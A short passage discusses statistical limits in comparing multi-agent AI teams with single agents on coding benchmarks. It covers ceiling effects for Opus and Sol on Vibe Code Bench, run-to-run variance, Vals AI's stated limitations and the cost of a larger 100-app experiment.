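Gains are hard to detect when scores are near the ceiling. Opus's team at maximum effort removed about a third of the single agent's failures, the same share as Sol's team did at medium effort. But Opus had only 10.2 points left to gain, while Sol had 22.4, so the improvement was significant only for Sol. Current models also score higher on the benchmark than earlier ones did. The best models completed 58 percent of its tasks when *Vibe Code Bench*, by Tran, Nashold and colleagues, introduced it.

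Many of these experiments ran each setup only once. In the thesis, a single agent's results changed between runs on 10 of the 30 puzzles. Single runs are least reliable when there is only one task, as in Cursor's SQLite experiment. They are less of a problem for Vals AI, whose 50 apps are separate attempts, so some of the luck averages out. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Agenten-Teams* that Vals AI lists single runs among its limits, along with the use of one benchmark and different harnesses for the two models.

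If Opus's 3.4-point gain at maximum effort is real, showing it with the usual confidence would take about 100 apps instead of 50. At $146 for each pair of runs, the experiment would cost about $14,600.
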